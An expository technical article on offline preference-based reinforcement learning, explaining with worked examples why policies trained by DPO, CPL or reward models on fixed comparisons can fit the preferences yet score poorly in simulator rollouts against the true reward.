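# Testing preference-trained policies by rollouts against the true reward, and why offline preference objectives can fail

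## How a policy is trained from comparisons and what an online test measures

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program from comparisons. A person or another program marks the better of two short stretches of behaviour, and training adjusts the decision-making program until its behaviour agrees with the marks. This suits tasks that are hard to write a score for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to express one as a function of the robot's sensors.

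In research, the task often does have a score, because it runs in a simulator whose designers wrote one. After training a program on a fixed set of comparisons, a researcher can therefore run it in the simulator and add up its score. A program that fits the comparisons well sometimes also scores well, but nothing in the training guarantees it. This is because training reduces the preference loss, which depends on how the program treats recorded behaviour, whereas the simulator score depends on the behaviour the program itself produces, much of which may not appear in the recordings.

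### A robot arm and a drawer

Many of these experiments use MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Sawyer arm with seven degrees of freedom that handles objects on a table, which the learner controls through low-level continuous actions. One task is opening a drawer.

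At each moment the simulator is in some state $s$: where the gripper is, where the drawer handle is, and so on. The arm takes an action $a$, a short list of numbers that moves the gripper. A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. After every action the simulator moves to a new state and computes a reward $r$, say a number that grows as the gripper nears the handle and the drawer slides out. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, sometimes with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, write the expected return of a policy as

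$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim p_0,\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t),\; s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{H} r_t \right].$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $T$ is the simulator's physics and $H$ is the length of the episode. Each action is sampled from the policy, $a_t \sim \pi$, so the policy also affects every state after the first through the physics. One episode run this way is an online rollout, and averaging the returns of many rollouts gives an estimate of $J(\pi)$.

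A segment $\sigma$ is a short sequence of states and actions, for instance 25 consecutive steps of the arm reaching for the drawer. A preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains pairs of segments and, for each pair, a label for which segment is better. The preferred segment is $\sigma^+$ and the other is $\sigma^-$. The dataset contains no rewards. Training is offline when the learner has only this fixed dataset, sometimes with additional unlabelled recordings, and cannot try actions in the simulator.

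### What a preference says about reward

To learn from the labels, a method needs some assumption about where they come from. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each segment has a hidden score $u$, and the chance that the labeller picks segment 1 over segment 2 is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1} + e^{u_2}} = \operatorname{logistic}(u_1 - u_2), \qquad \operatorname{logistic}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

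Christiano and colleagues compare the preference model to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scored option's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. This creates a difficulty for offline learning because, as *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes, the policy still has to achieve a high cumulative return, but the preferences identify rewards only through differences in return.

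That leaves open what the score $u$ is. The usual answer, and the one Christiano and colleagues adopted, is the sum of the rewards in the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge something else, namely how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. They call this regret:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

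$V^*(s)$ is the return that the best possible policy collects from state $s$. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ first and following the best policy after that. Their difference, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, is the advantage of the action, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. In the regret model, the score $u$ is the sum of the advantages.

Suppose the reward in the drawer task is −1 per step until the drawer is open, and the best policy would need 60 steps from the arm's current position. In one 25-step segment, the gripper heads straight for the handle, so 35 steps remain. In another, it wanders away and ends 85 steps from opening the drawer. Both segments have a summed reward of −25, so the summed-reward model gives each an equal chance of being preferred. But the direct segment has a regret of 0 and the wandering one has a regret of 50, because it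 used 25 steps and left the arm 25 steps further from the goal. The regret model therefore predicts that the direct segment is almost certain to be preferred. Knox and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one car is speeding towards a brick wall and another has just escaped the wall with a scrape. The summed-reward model favours the car about to crash, because only the scraped car has lost any reward so far.

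Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did, and also led to better policies. However, regret depends on $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which are hard to compute for a reward that is still being learned, and labellers must be able to tell good play from bad. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) accepts the finding but still calls summed reward appealing, because it is simpler to use and so much research builds on it. Human labels also do not always look like regret. On one dataset for a simulated walking robot, a regret-based method scored 48.3, while a competing method with a reward model scored 76.6. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) suspect that this is because one person labelled all the data using rules planned in advance.

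### Two routes to a policy

The older method first trains a reward model, a network $\hat r$ that estimates the reward for a state and an action. Training adjusts the network until its summed estimates, put into the Bradley–Terry formula, predict the labels. Ordinary reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that maximises total $\hat r$. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the policy kept acting during training, and labellers kept receiving new clips of its behaviour. The offline version has no such loop. Typically, as An and colleagues describe it, the reward model is used to add estimated rewards to a large unlabelled dataset, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the result.

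This process can go wrong in several places. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Inverse Preference Learning* that errors in the reward model pass into the value estimates and then into the policy. An and colleagues plotted predicted against true reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that the reward model had failed to capture the structure of the true reward.

The newer approach fits the policy to the preferences directly, with no separate reward model. It also takes less compute. When training from images, Hejna and colleagues' direct method used 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours, while a reward-model pipeline used 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours. The two direct preference objectives most relevant here are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which comes from work on language models, and Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which its inventors tested on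 robot control.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal that language-model training already had. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the policy should earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before preference training. A constant $\beta$ sets how much each unit of distance costs. This problem has an exact solution:

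$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

In words, take the reference policy, multiply up the responses with high reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Write $\Delta_r(x,y) = \log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the change in a response's log-probability from the reference policy to the solution. Solving for the reward then gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,[\Delta_r(x,y) + \log Z(x)]$, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

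$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \operatorname{logistic}\big( \beta\, [\Delta_\theta(x, y_w) - \Delta_\theta(x, y_l)] \big) \Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the other one. The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\Delta_\theta$ is the change in log-probability from the reference policy to $\pi_\theta$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset.

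CPL does something similar for sequences of actions, starting from regret. It borrows a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a variant in which the policy earns a bonus, of size $\alpha$, for keeping its actions varied. In that setting the advantage of an action is just a multiple of its log-probability under the best policy: $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. So wherever the regret model has an advantage, one can write the policy instead. With $S_\theta(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ as the score of a segment, the loss of Hejna and colleagues is

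$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^+, \sigma^-) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \frac{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+)} + e^{S_\theta(\sigma^-)}} \right].$$

The sum in $S_\theta$ runs over the steps of the segment, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the log-probabilities count.

Both losses have the form $-\log \operatorname{logistic}(m)$, and in both the margin $m$ is a difference of log-probabilities:

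$$m_{\text{DPO}} = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right], \qquad m_{\text{CPL}} = S_\theta(\sigma^+) - S_\theta(\sigma^-).$$

Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their framework, in which every segment is a single step and both segments start in the same state. The prompt is the state and the whole response is one action. Summed reward and regret then predict the same preferences, so the choice between them doesn't matter for DPO, though it does for robots.

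A margin of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing, and a margin of 1 gives 0.31. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO reaches a margin of 1 if training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the other by 5. It reaches the same margin if the first falls by 5 and the second by 15. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert lists as one of DPO's core issues that the optimisation only increases the gap between the two responses. Many different policies can therefore reach the same loss.

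In their MetaWorld experiments with a robot arm, Hejna and colleagues computed the log-probability of an action as minus the squared distance between that action and the policy's output. The margin therefore depends only on how close the policy's outputs at the recorded states are to the recorded actions, and the CPL loss is low when they are closer to the actions of the preferred segment than to those of the other. If the gripper ends up two centimetres to the left of the handle, in a position that no segment contains, the loss has no term for what the policy does next. $J(\pi)$ does account for it, because it averages over the trajectories the policy produces, whereas $\mathcal{L}$ averages over the fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

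### Why a simulator permits the test

When a task has no known reward, people can check a trained policy only by watching it and judging how well it did. A simulator with a coded reward allows a stricter test. In the setup Knox and colleagues describe, researchers use the ground-truth reward to generate preferences when no human provides them, hide it from the learner, and then evaluate the trained policies against it. The labels and the final score thus come from the same reward, and the researcher knows exactly what the labels were supposed to convey.

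The program that writes the labels is called a scripted labeller. The simplest kind adds up the true reward in each segment and always picks the larger sum. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside their human contractors. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered it too perfect to stand in for a person and built a set of flawed ones. One picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and one flips 10% of its answers. Another gives more weight to the end of the clip, to imitate a viewer with a short memory. Others skip a pair when both segments are poor, or declare a tie when the sums are close. They tested two algorithms that, unlike offline methods, could keep acting in the simulator, and these often did badly when the labeller could give wrong answers. A policy's score with a perfect labeller therefore tends to overestimate its score with human labels.

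Labels based on regret are harder to produce, because the simulator's code contains the reward but not $V^*$ or $Q^*$. Hejna and colleagues first trained a separate expert policy to 100% success with the true reward, then used its value estimates to label the segments. They tried several formulas for the advantage that are equivalent in theory but produced different labels in practice. *PAWS* (2026) more simply derives the preferences from the log-probabilities that the best available expert policy assigns to the actions. Hejna and colleagues had also tried this but got better results by adding up the true rewards in the segment and correcting for the estimated values of its first and last states. So a label "from the true reward" can contain errors from a trained network. The rollout score avoids these errors because it uses the coded reward or the simulator's own criterion of success.

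An experiment by Hejna and Sadigh shows the whole procedure. Their method, Inverse Preference Learning, also does without a reward network, although it still learns a $Q$-function. For each of five MetaWorld tasks, they recorded 400 episodes of 500 steps, or 200,000 steps per task. A hundred episodes came from each of four sources: a hand-written expert controller with random noise added to its actions, the same controller aiming at a different arrangement of the task, a controller for a different task, and uniformly random actions. They cut random 25-step segments from these recordings, paired them, and labelled each pair by comparing the two segments' total true reward. The datasets held 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 comparisons. The learner trained only on these segments and labels, and every 2,500 training steps the researchers ran the current policy in the simulator for 20 episodes.

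With 500 comparisons the policy opened the drawer in 62% of the episodes, and with 4,000 in 97%. On a harder task, Assembly, it never succeeded in more than 5.5%. The labeller applied its rule without error on both tasks, so noise in the labels cannot explain the gap. These figures are success rates, which Lee and colleagues also report on MetaWorld, rather than returns. The labels were produced from reward summed over 25 steps, which is related to success rate but is not the same quantity.

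### Loss, accuracy and return

Papers in this field report three quantities that are easy to take for one another.

The preference loss is the average of $-\log \operatorname{logistic}(m)$ over pairs in the dataset. It depends on both the size and sign of each margin, so a few large negative margins can dominate it. Suppose a policy has a margin of 3 on nine pairs and −10 on a tenth. It orders nine of the ten pairs correctly, but its average loss is about 1.04, which is worse than guessing.

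Held-out preference accuracy is the share of correctly ordered pairs among comparisons kept out of training. It ignores the size of the margins. Researchers mostly use it, or the loss on the same pairs, to catch overfitting; Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the comparisons for each of their reward predictors. For DPO, accuracy can also mislead because "correctly ordered" has two meanings. It can mean that the margin is positive, so the policy has moved towards the preferred response relative to the reference policy, or that the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Suppose the reference policy's log-probability for the preferred response is 20 lower than for the other one, and training reduces the gap to 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 1 and the loss looks good, but the policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to produce the worse response. *Preference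 Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses the stricter second meaning, and therefore tracks the DPO loss separately for pairs grouped by whether the model ordered them correctly before and after training.

The true return $J(\pi)$ is computed with the ground-truth reward, and only rollouts measure it directly. Lee and colleagues divide it by the return of a policy trained on the true reward to make it comparable across tasks. A value of 1 means that the policy trained from comparisons has the same true return as the one trained on the true reward.

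A model with a lower DPO loss can have a lower win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs a small example with two language models, whose DPO losses are 0.51 and 0.78. The model with the lower loss beats the original model only 54% of the time, while the other beats it 67% of the time. A shortage of comparisons cannot explain this, because the loss is averaged over the correct distribution of responses and not over a fixed dataset. The mismatch arises because the DPO loss depends on the original model's margins, while the win rate depends on how the new model distributes probability across responses.

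Something similar happens when policies are trained using a learned reward model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared several ways of learning a reward model. The resulting models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but policies trained on them with an offline algorithm performed about equally well in rollouts across 12 control tasks, with five runs each.

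## Why many different policies fit the same preferences equally well

A preference dataset fixes a limited number of margins, while a policy has a probability for every action in every state. Hejna and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves, using a task small enough to solve by hand. It has one state and three actions, and the dataset compares only $a_1$ with $a_2$. If $a_1$ wins $c_1$ of the comparisons and $a_2$ wins $c_2$, the CPL loss is lowest when

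$$\alpha \log \pi(a_1) - \alpha \log \pi(a_2) = \log \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

The third action does not appear in this condition. When $a_1$ and $a_2$ each win half the time, the right-hand side is zero, and every policy that gives them equal probability has the lowest possible loss. The policies $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$ and $[0.1, 0.1, 0.8]$ both reach this minimum of 0.69 per comparison.

Now suppose the true rewards are 1, 1 and −1. They agree with the labels, because two actions with equal rewards should each win half of their comparisons. The expected rewards of the two policies are

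$$0.5(1) + 0.5(1) + 0(-1) = 1.0, \qquad 0.1(1) + 0.1(1) + 0.8(-1) = -0.6.$$

So the first policy is optimal and the second is bad, but their losses are identical. Holding out some of the comparisons for validation wouldn't help, since those also involve only $a_1$ and $a_2$. We also can't tell from the data that $a_3$ is bad. A reward of +5 for $a_3$ would fit the labels just as well, and then the second policy would score 4.2 and the first 1.0.

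Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL always learns the best policy for *some* reward function. The policy $[0.1, 0.1, 0.8]$ is optimal for one too, because with $\alpha = 1$ it is the maximum-entropy optimum for rewards of −2.3, −2.3 and −0.2, which make $a_3$ the best action.

### The changes that leave the loss alone

To generalise the example, we can write $\log \pi$ as a vector with one entry for every state-action pair. Each comparison $i$ then becomes a vector $x_i$ of the same length. For each step $t$, it has $\gamma^t$ in the entry for the preferred segment's pair and $-\gamma^t$ in the entry for the other segment's pair, with zeros everywhere else. The margin is $\alpha\, x_i^\top \log \pi$. Stacking these vectors as rows gives the comparison matrix $X$, and the loss depends on the policy only through $X \log \pi$.

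The null space of $X$ is the set of vectors $u$ for which $Xu = 0$. Adding such a vector to $\log \pi$ does not change any margin, so the loss stays the same. In the three-action case, each row is $[1, -1, 0]$ or its negative. Changing the policy from $[0.4, 0.4, 0.2]$ to $[0.1, 0.1, 0.8]$ adds −1.39 to the first two log-probabilities and +1.39 to the third, and the first two changes cancel in every row.

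The probabilities in each state must still sum to one. Hejna and colleagues satisfy this constraint by using an action that the dataset doesn't contain. Its column in $X$ is all zeros, so its log-probability can take any value. One can lower the log-probabilities of the recorded actions along the null space and give the spare probability to the unseen action.

Each comparison removes at most one direction in which the policy can change without affecting how well it fits the preferences. Requiring action probabilities to sum to one removes one more direction per state. A toy task with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 state-action pairs, so 500 comparisons leave at least 8,500 directions (10,000 − 1,000 − 500). A robot arm has continuous states and actions, so the number of pairs is unlimited.

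Policies that fit the same preferences equally well can differ on recorded actions as well as unseen ones. A comparison of two 25-step segments gives one label for 50 recorded actions. Ignoring discounting, a segment's score stays the same if the log-probability of the recorded action rises by 1 at step 3 and falls by 1 at step 17. If the gripper closes on the drawer handle at step 17, the return may still change a lot.

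Something similar can happen with the squared-distance policies that Hejna and colleagues used for MetaWorld. Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle on the left, with action $(-1, 0)$, or on the right, with action $(1, 0)$, and each is preferred in half of the comparisons between them. The CPL loss is lowest when the policy's output is equally far from both actions. This is true of every point on the line midway between them, including $(0, 0)$, which sends the arm straight into the obstacle. Always going left would avoid the obstacle, but with $\alpha = 1$ its loss is about 2.0, compared with 0.69 for an output of $(0, 0)$.

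Better optimisation doesn't solve this problem. The CPL loss is convex in $\log \pi$, so it has no bad local minima, but it isn't strictly convex, and its minimum can be a large flat region. A neural network's parameters affect many states at once, which narrows the choice of policies within this region but doesn't guarantee that a good one remains.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy, but the theorem assumes an unlimited number of preferences, and its proof requires the learned preference probabilities to match the labeller's for *all possible* segments. Every action therefore has to appear in the comparisons. A million more comparisons between $a_1$ and $a_2$ would determine the ratio of their probabilities more precisely, but would not constrain the probability of $a_3$ any further.

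Comparisons between $a_1$ and $a_3$ would leave only one policy that fits. With rewards of 1 and −1 and $\alpha = 1$, $a_1$ should win 88% of them, which gives a policy of roughly $[0.47, 0.47, 0.06]$. When the dataset is fixed and has gaps, Hejna and colleagues instead add a regulariser that favours recorded actions.

### DPO and the response that nobody compared

Many different policies can also fit the same preferences equally well under DPO, even though it measures each policy against a reference policy. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compare DPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for the second stage of the two-stage route. PPO learns from responses that the language model generates during training, and a penalty keeps the model close to the reference policy. In language-model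 work, the two-stage procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Their counterexample has three possible responses and a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero when $b = 0$ for any positive $a$. A policy can therefore put 0.9 on $y_3$, a response absent from the data, and still have zero loss. PPO cannot arrive at this policy, because the exact solution of its objective multiplies each reference probability by a positive factor, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

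PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's, according to the accompanying theorem. The exact solution from which DPO starts converts any reward model that minimises the preference loss into a policy. This policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, which is the minimum, so every PPO solution is also a DPO solution. The subset is proper because the counterexample gives a DPO solution that PPO cannot produce.

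The second half depends heavily on the reference policy giving $y_3$ zero probability. If that probability were tiny but nonzero, a reward model could assign $y_3$ a huge reward, since no comparison involves it, and the exact PPO solution could also put probability 0.9 on $y_3$. A reward model trained on the same comparisons is just as unconstrained as the policy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute PPO's advantage to its penalty, which applies to responses the model generates, including ones outside the dataset.

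One experiment tested the idea with small neural networks, 8 prompts and 8 responses, using a dataset that covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overvalued some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) repeats the subset result and advises against DPO when the preference data cover the possible responses poorly.

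DPO can fail even when the reference policy gives every response some probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) considers a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. A policy then minimises the DPO loss whenever the losing responses have vanishing probability and the winning ones have any positive probability, so nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the dataset. The constant $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches such a solution, but the set of solutions is the same for every positive $\beta$.

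### How much the data must cover

A weakness of these DPO examples is that one response always beats the other, which the Bradley–Terry model allows only if the gap between their rewards is infinite. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object to Xu and colleagues' construction on this ground in *The Importance of Online Data*. (The objection doesn't apply to the three-action example, where each action wins half the time.) They assume bounded rewards and a DPO policy that has learned the reward accurately on the reference policy's responses, and ask what else the data must provide.

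The answer depends on coverage. Under their *global* condition, there is a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y.$$

"Every policy" includes one that always produces the reference policy's rarest response, so the reference policy has to give each response a probability of at least $1/C$. For ten-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $C$ is at least about $10^{47}$.

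Song and colleagues prove that global coverage suffices for DPO, with a shortfall from the best policy of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward. They also prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. For example, let the reference policy give $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and $y_3$ none. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ both have a true reward of 0, and let $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability from the reference policy. Suppose this reward is too low by 0.1 for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Then the log-probability of each has fallen by 1, so each has a probability of about 0.18, and the remaining 0.63 has gone to $y_3$.

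Song and colleagues give such a policy a score of minus infinity because their score subtracts $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The divergence is infinite if the policy can produce a response that the reference policy never would. A simulator's score has no KL term. If the true reward of $y_3$ is −1, the expected reward falls from 0 to −0.63, which is still a substantial drop.

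In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) consider it unclear whether DPO would ever produce the policy in Song and colleagues' construction. In the numerical version, this policy minimises the DPO loss because both log-probabilities fall equally, which keeps the margin at zero. However, the reference policy also minimises the loss, so with balanced labels, training that starts there is already at a minimum and need not move. Coverage results describe which solutions the loss permits, but the solution DPO reaches depends on the path of training.

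RLHF requires only that the reference policy cover the policies within some KL divergence of itself, which is a weaker, *local* condition. This suffices because the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy. If the reward model's outputs always lie between $-R$ and $R$, leaving the reference policy can raise the estimated reward by at most $2R$, so the optimum cannot have a KL divergence above $2R/\beta$. The method is "online" here because the algorithm must sample from the current policy to compute the penalty. A learned reward model still scores these samples, whereas an online test scores its rollouts with the true reward.

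The local condition may be much weaker and still guarantee little. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit on the KL divergence is 20. A policy within that limit can make one response certain even if the reference policy produces it once in 485 million tries. Song and colleagues point out that this factor grows exponentially with the limit. They also concede that a reward model with unbounded outputs would let RLHF fail in the same way as DPO.

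HyPO, a method proposed in the same paper, adds a KL penalty, computed on fresh unlabelled samples, to the DPO loss. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's summaries won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO's, and its KL divergence was 49, against 69 for DPO. These results suggest that the penalty helps in practice, though they come from three random seeds and HyPO still did worse than PPO.

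A dataset can also have coverage in a weaker sense, without containing every response. Song and colleagues construct an example in which the reward is a linear function of a response's features. The dataset lacks the best response but is varied enough to learn the function's weights. DPO then lowers the probability of every response in the dataset and correctly raises that of the best one. Similarly, in robot control, a gripper position that appears in no segment may be close enough to recorded ones for the network to output a sensible action. Unseen behaviour may therefore be good or bad, and the preference loss alone can't show which.

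### A policy too simple for the reward

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can make a policy worse even when neither limited data nor poor coverage is a problem. A policy with a finite number of parameters can express only a limited set of implicit rewards. DPO selects the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often the dataset compares them. An estimator is misspecified when the truth lies outside the set it can choose from. This is generally the case for a language model, because possible prompts and responses vastly outnumber parameters.

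The example again has three responses, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises $\theta$ to make the first, which is better, more likely relative to the third. With $\beta = 2$, $\theta$ settles near 0.5, and the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The expected reward drops from 2.0 to 1.88, even though every label came from the true reward, labels were unlimited, and the starting policy satisfied the global condition with $C = 3$. If most of the comparisons had been between the first and second responses,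 DPO would have lowered $\theta$ and improved the policy.

Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is sufficient, but their theorem assumes that the DPO policy has already learned the reward accurately. The one-parameter policy in this example cannot do that, so Gopalan and colleagues are also right to conclude that global coverage is not sufficient. The example shows that the choice of pairs to label can determine whether training helps or harms, even when every label is correct.

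### When the direct and two-stage routes agree

If the policy is too simple, a separate reward model may help. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) works out when it does, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The paper measures performance as the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy class express the best policy? | Result |
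|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes match exactly; otherwise either can win |

Swamy and colleagues had already proved the equality for matching classes. Shi and colleagues expect the second row to be more common in practice than the third, because the policy usually has to learn a harder function than the reward model does. In their example of a two-token response, the reward model can score each token separately, but the policy must account for the rewards of every possible second token to choose the first one well. The same should be true of a robot arm, where the reward may be a short formula about distances, but the best action depends on the physics of the next hundred steps.

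This difference also affects how much data each method needs. Suppose the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. In Shi and colleagues' construction, the number of samples needed to reach a given error is proportional to $k \log d$ for a reward model and to $d$ for DPO. For $k = 10$ and $d = 10{,}000$, that means roughly 92 samples for the reward model and 10,000 for DPO, up to constant factors. In their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, ordinary reward learning also came out ahead of the reward implicit in DPO as they cut the training set from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000.

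Drawing fresh comparisons from the current policy solves only part of the problem. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) shows that the coverage gap between DPO's objective and RLHF's vanishes as the number of such samples grows, although a learned labeller adds its own errors. But Shi and colleagues give a case (second row of the table) where DPO remains worse than RLHF even with fresh samples, because more coverage cannot make a policy express something outside its class.

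Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF agree only if the reference policy is good enough. The RLHF optimum's log-probability gap between two responses equals the reference policy's gap plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. If the reference policy favours the worse response strongly enough, the optimum does too, as in the earlier example where training only halved a log-probability gap of 20. They conclude that in that case DPO and RLHF have fundamentally different objectives.

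That conclusion seems too strong when data is unlimited and the policy is fully flexible. DPO's loss is then lowest at exactly the same gap, so the methods agree, as in the first row of the table, but the policy they agree on ranks the two responses wrongly. Yang and colleagues' condition is still useful as a warning about the reference policy. With finitely many labels, all favouring the same response, the DPO loss has no minimum at a finite margin, and the two methods can produce different policies.

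### From one choice to fifty

So far each policy has made a single choice. A robot makes one at every step, and a small amount of probability on a bad unseen action can then ruin most episodes. Return to the three-action case and suppose that $a_3$ is irreversible, like knocking an object off the table. The policies $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$ and $[0.475, 0.475, 0.05]$ have the same preference loss. If the robot faces this choice 50 times, the first policy completes every episode intact. The second gets through with probability

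$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08,$$

so about 92% of its episodes include the irreversible action at least once. To keep 90% of 50-step episodes intact, the chance per step would have to be about 0.2%. In a 500-step episode, the length Hejna and Sadigh recorded for MetaWorld, even 0.1% per step leaves only 61% intact.

The calculation assumes that the chance is the same at every step and that recovery is impossible. Either assumption can be wrong. An arm that misses a drawer handle can often reach for it again, which makes the true figure better than the calculated one. But an unseen action may lead to an unseen state, where the policy has even less information to guide it and further errors become more likely.

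*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* gives a more formal account of how difficulty grows with the length of an episode. Its method learns a reward from comparisons of whole trajectories and then chooses a policy pessimistically, giving low value estimates to behaviour that the data do not support. Because of the pessimism, the dataset needs to cover only the best policy, a much weaker requirement than covering every policy. For $n$ comparisons and episodes of $H$ steps, the shortfall in return is at most of order

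$$H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C^*}{n}},$$

where $C^*$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy reaches a state-action pair and how often the dataset's policy does. At a fixed $C^*$, an episode twice as long requires about 16 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

This result applies to tasks where the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. The same work proves that when an episode succeeds only if every step does, and the labels record only whether the episode succeeded, there are tasks for which the number of trajectories needed doubles with each additional step. For 50 steps, bringing the expected shortfall in success probability below one in eight can take more than 280 trillion trajectories, even when the dataset covers the best policy well. These are worst cases, built so that almost no trajectory has an informative label.

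## How training moves probability away from the preference data

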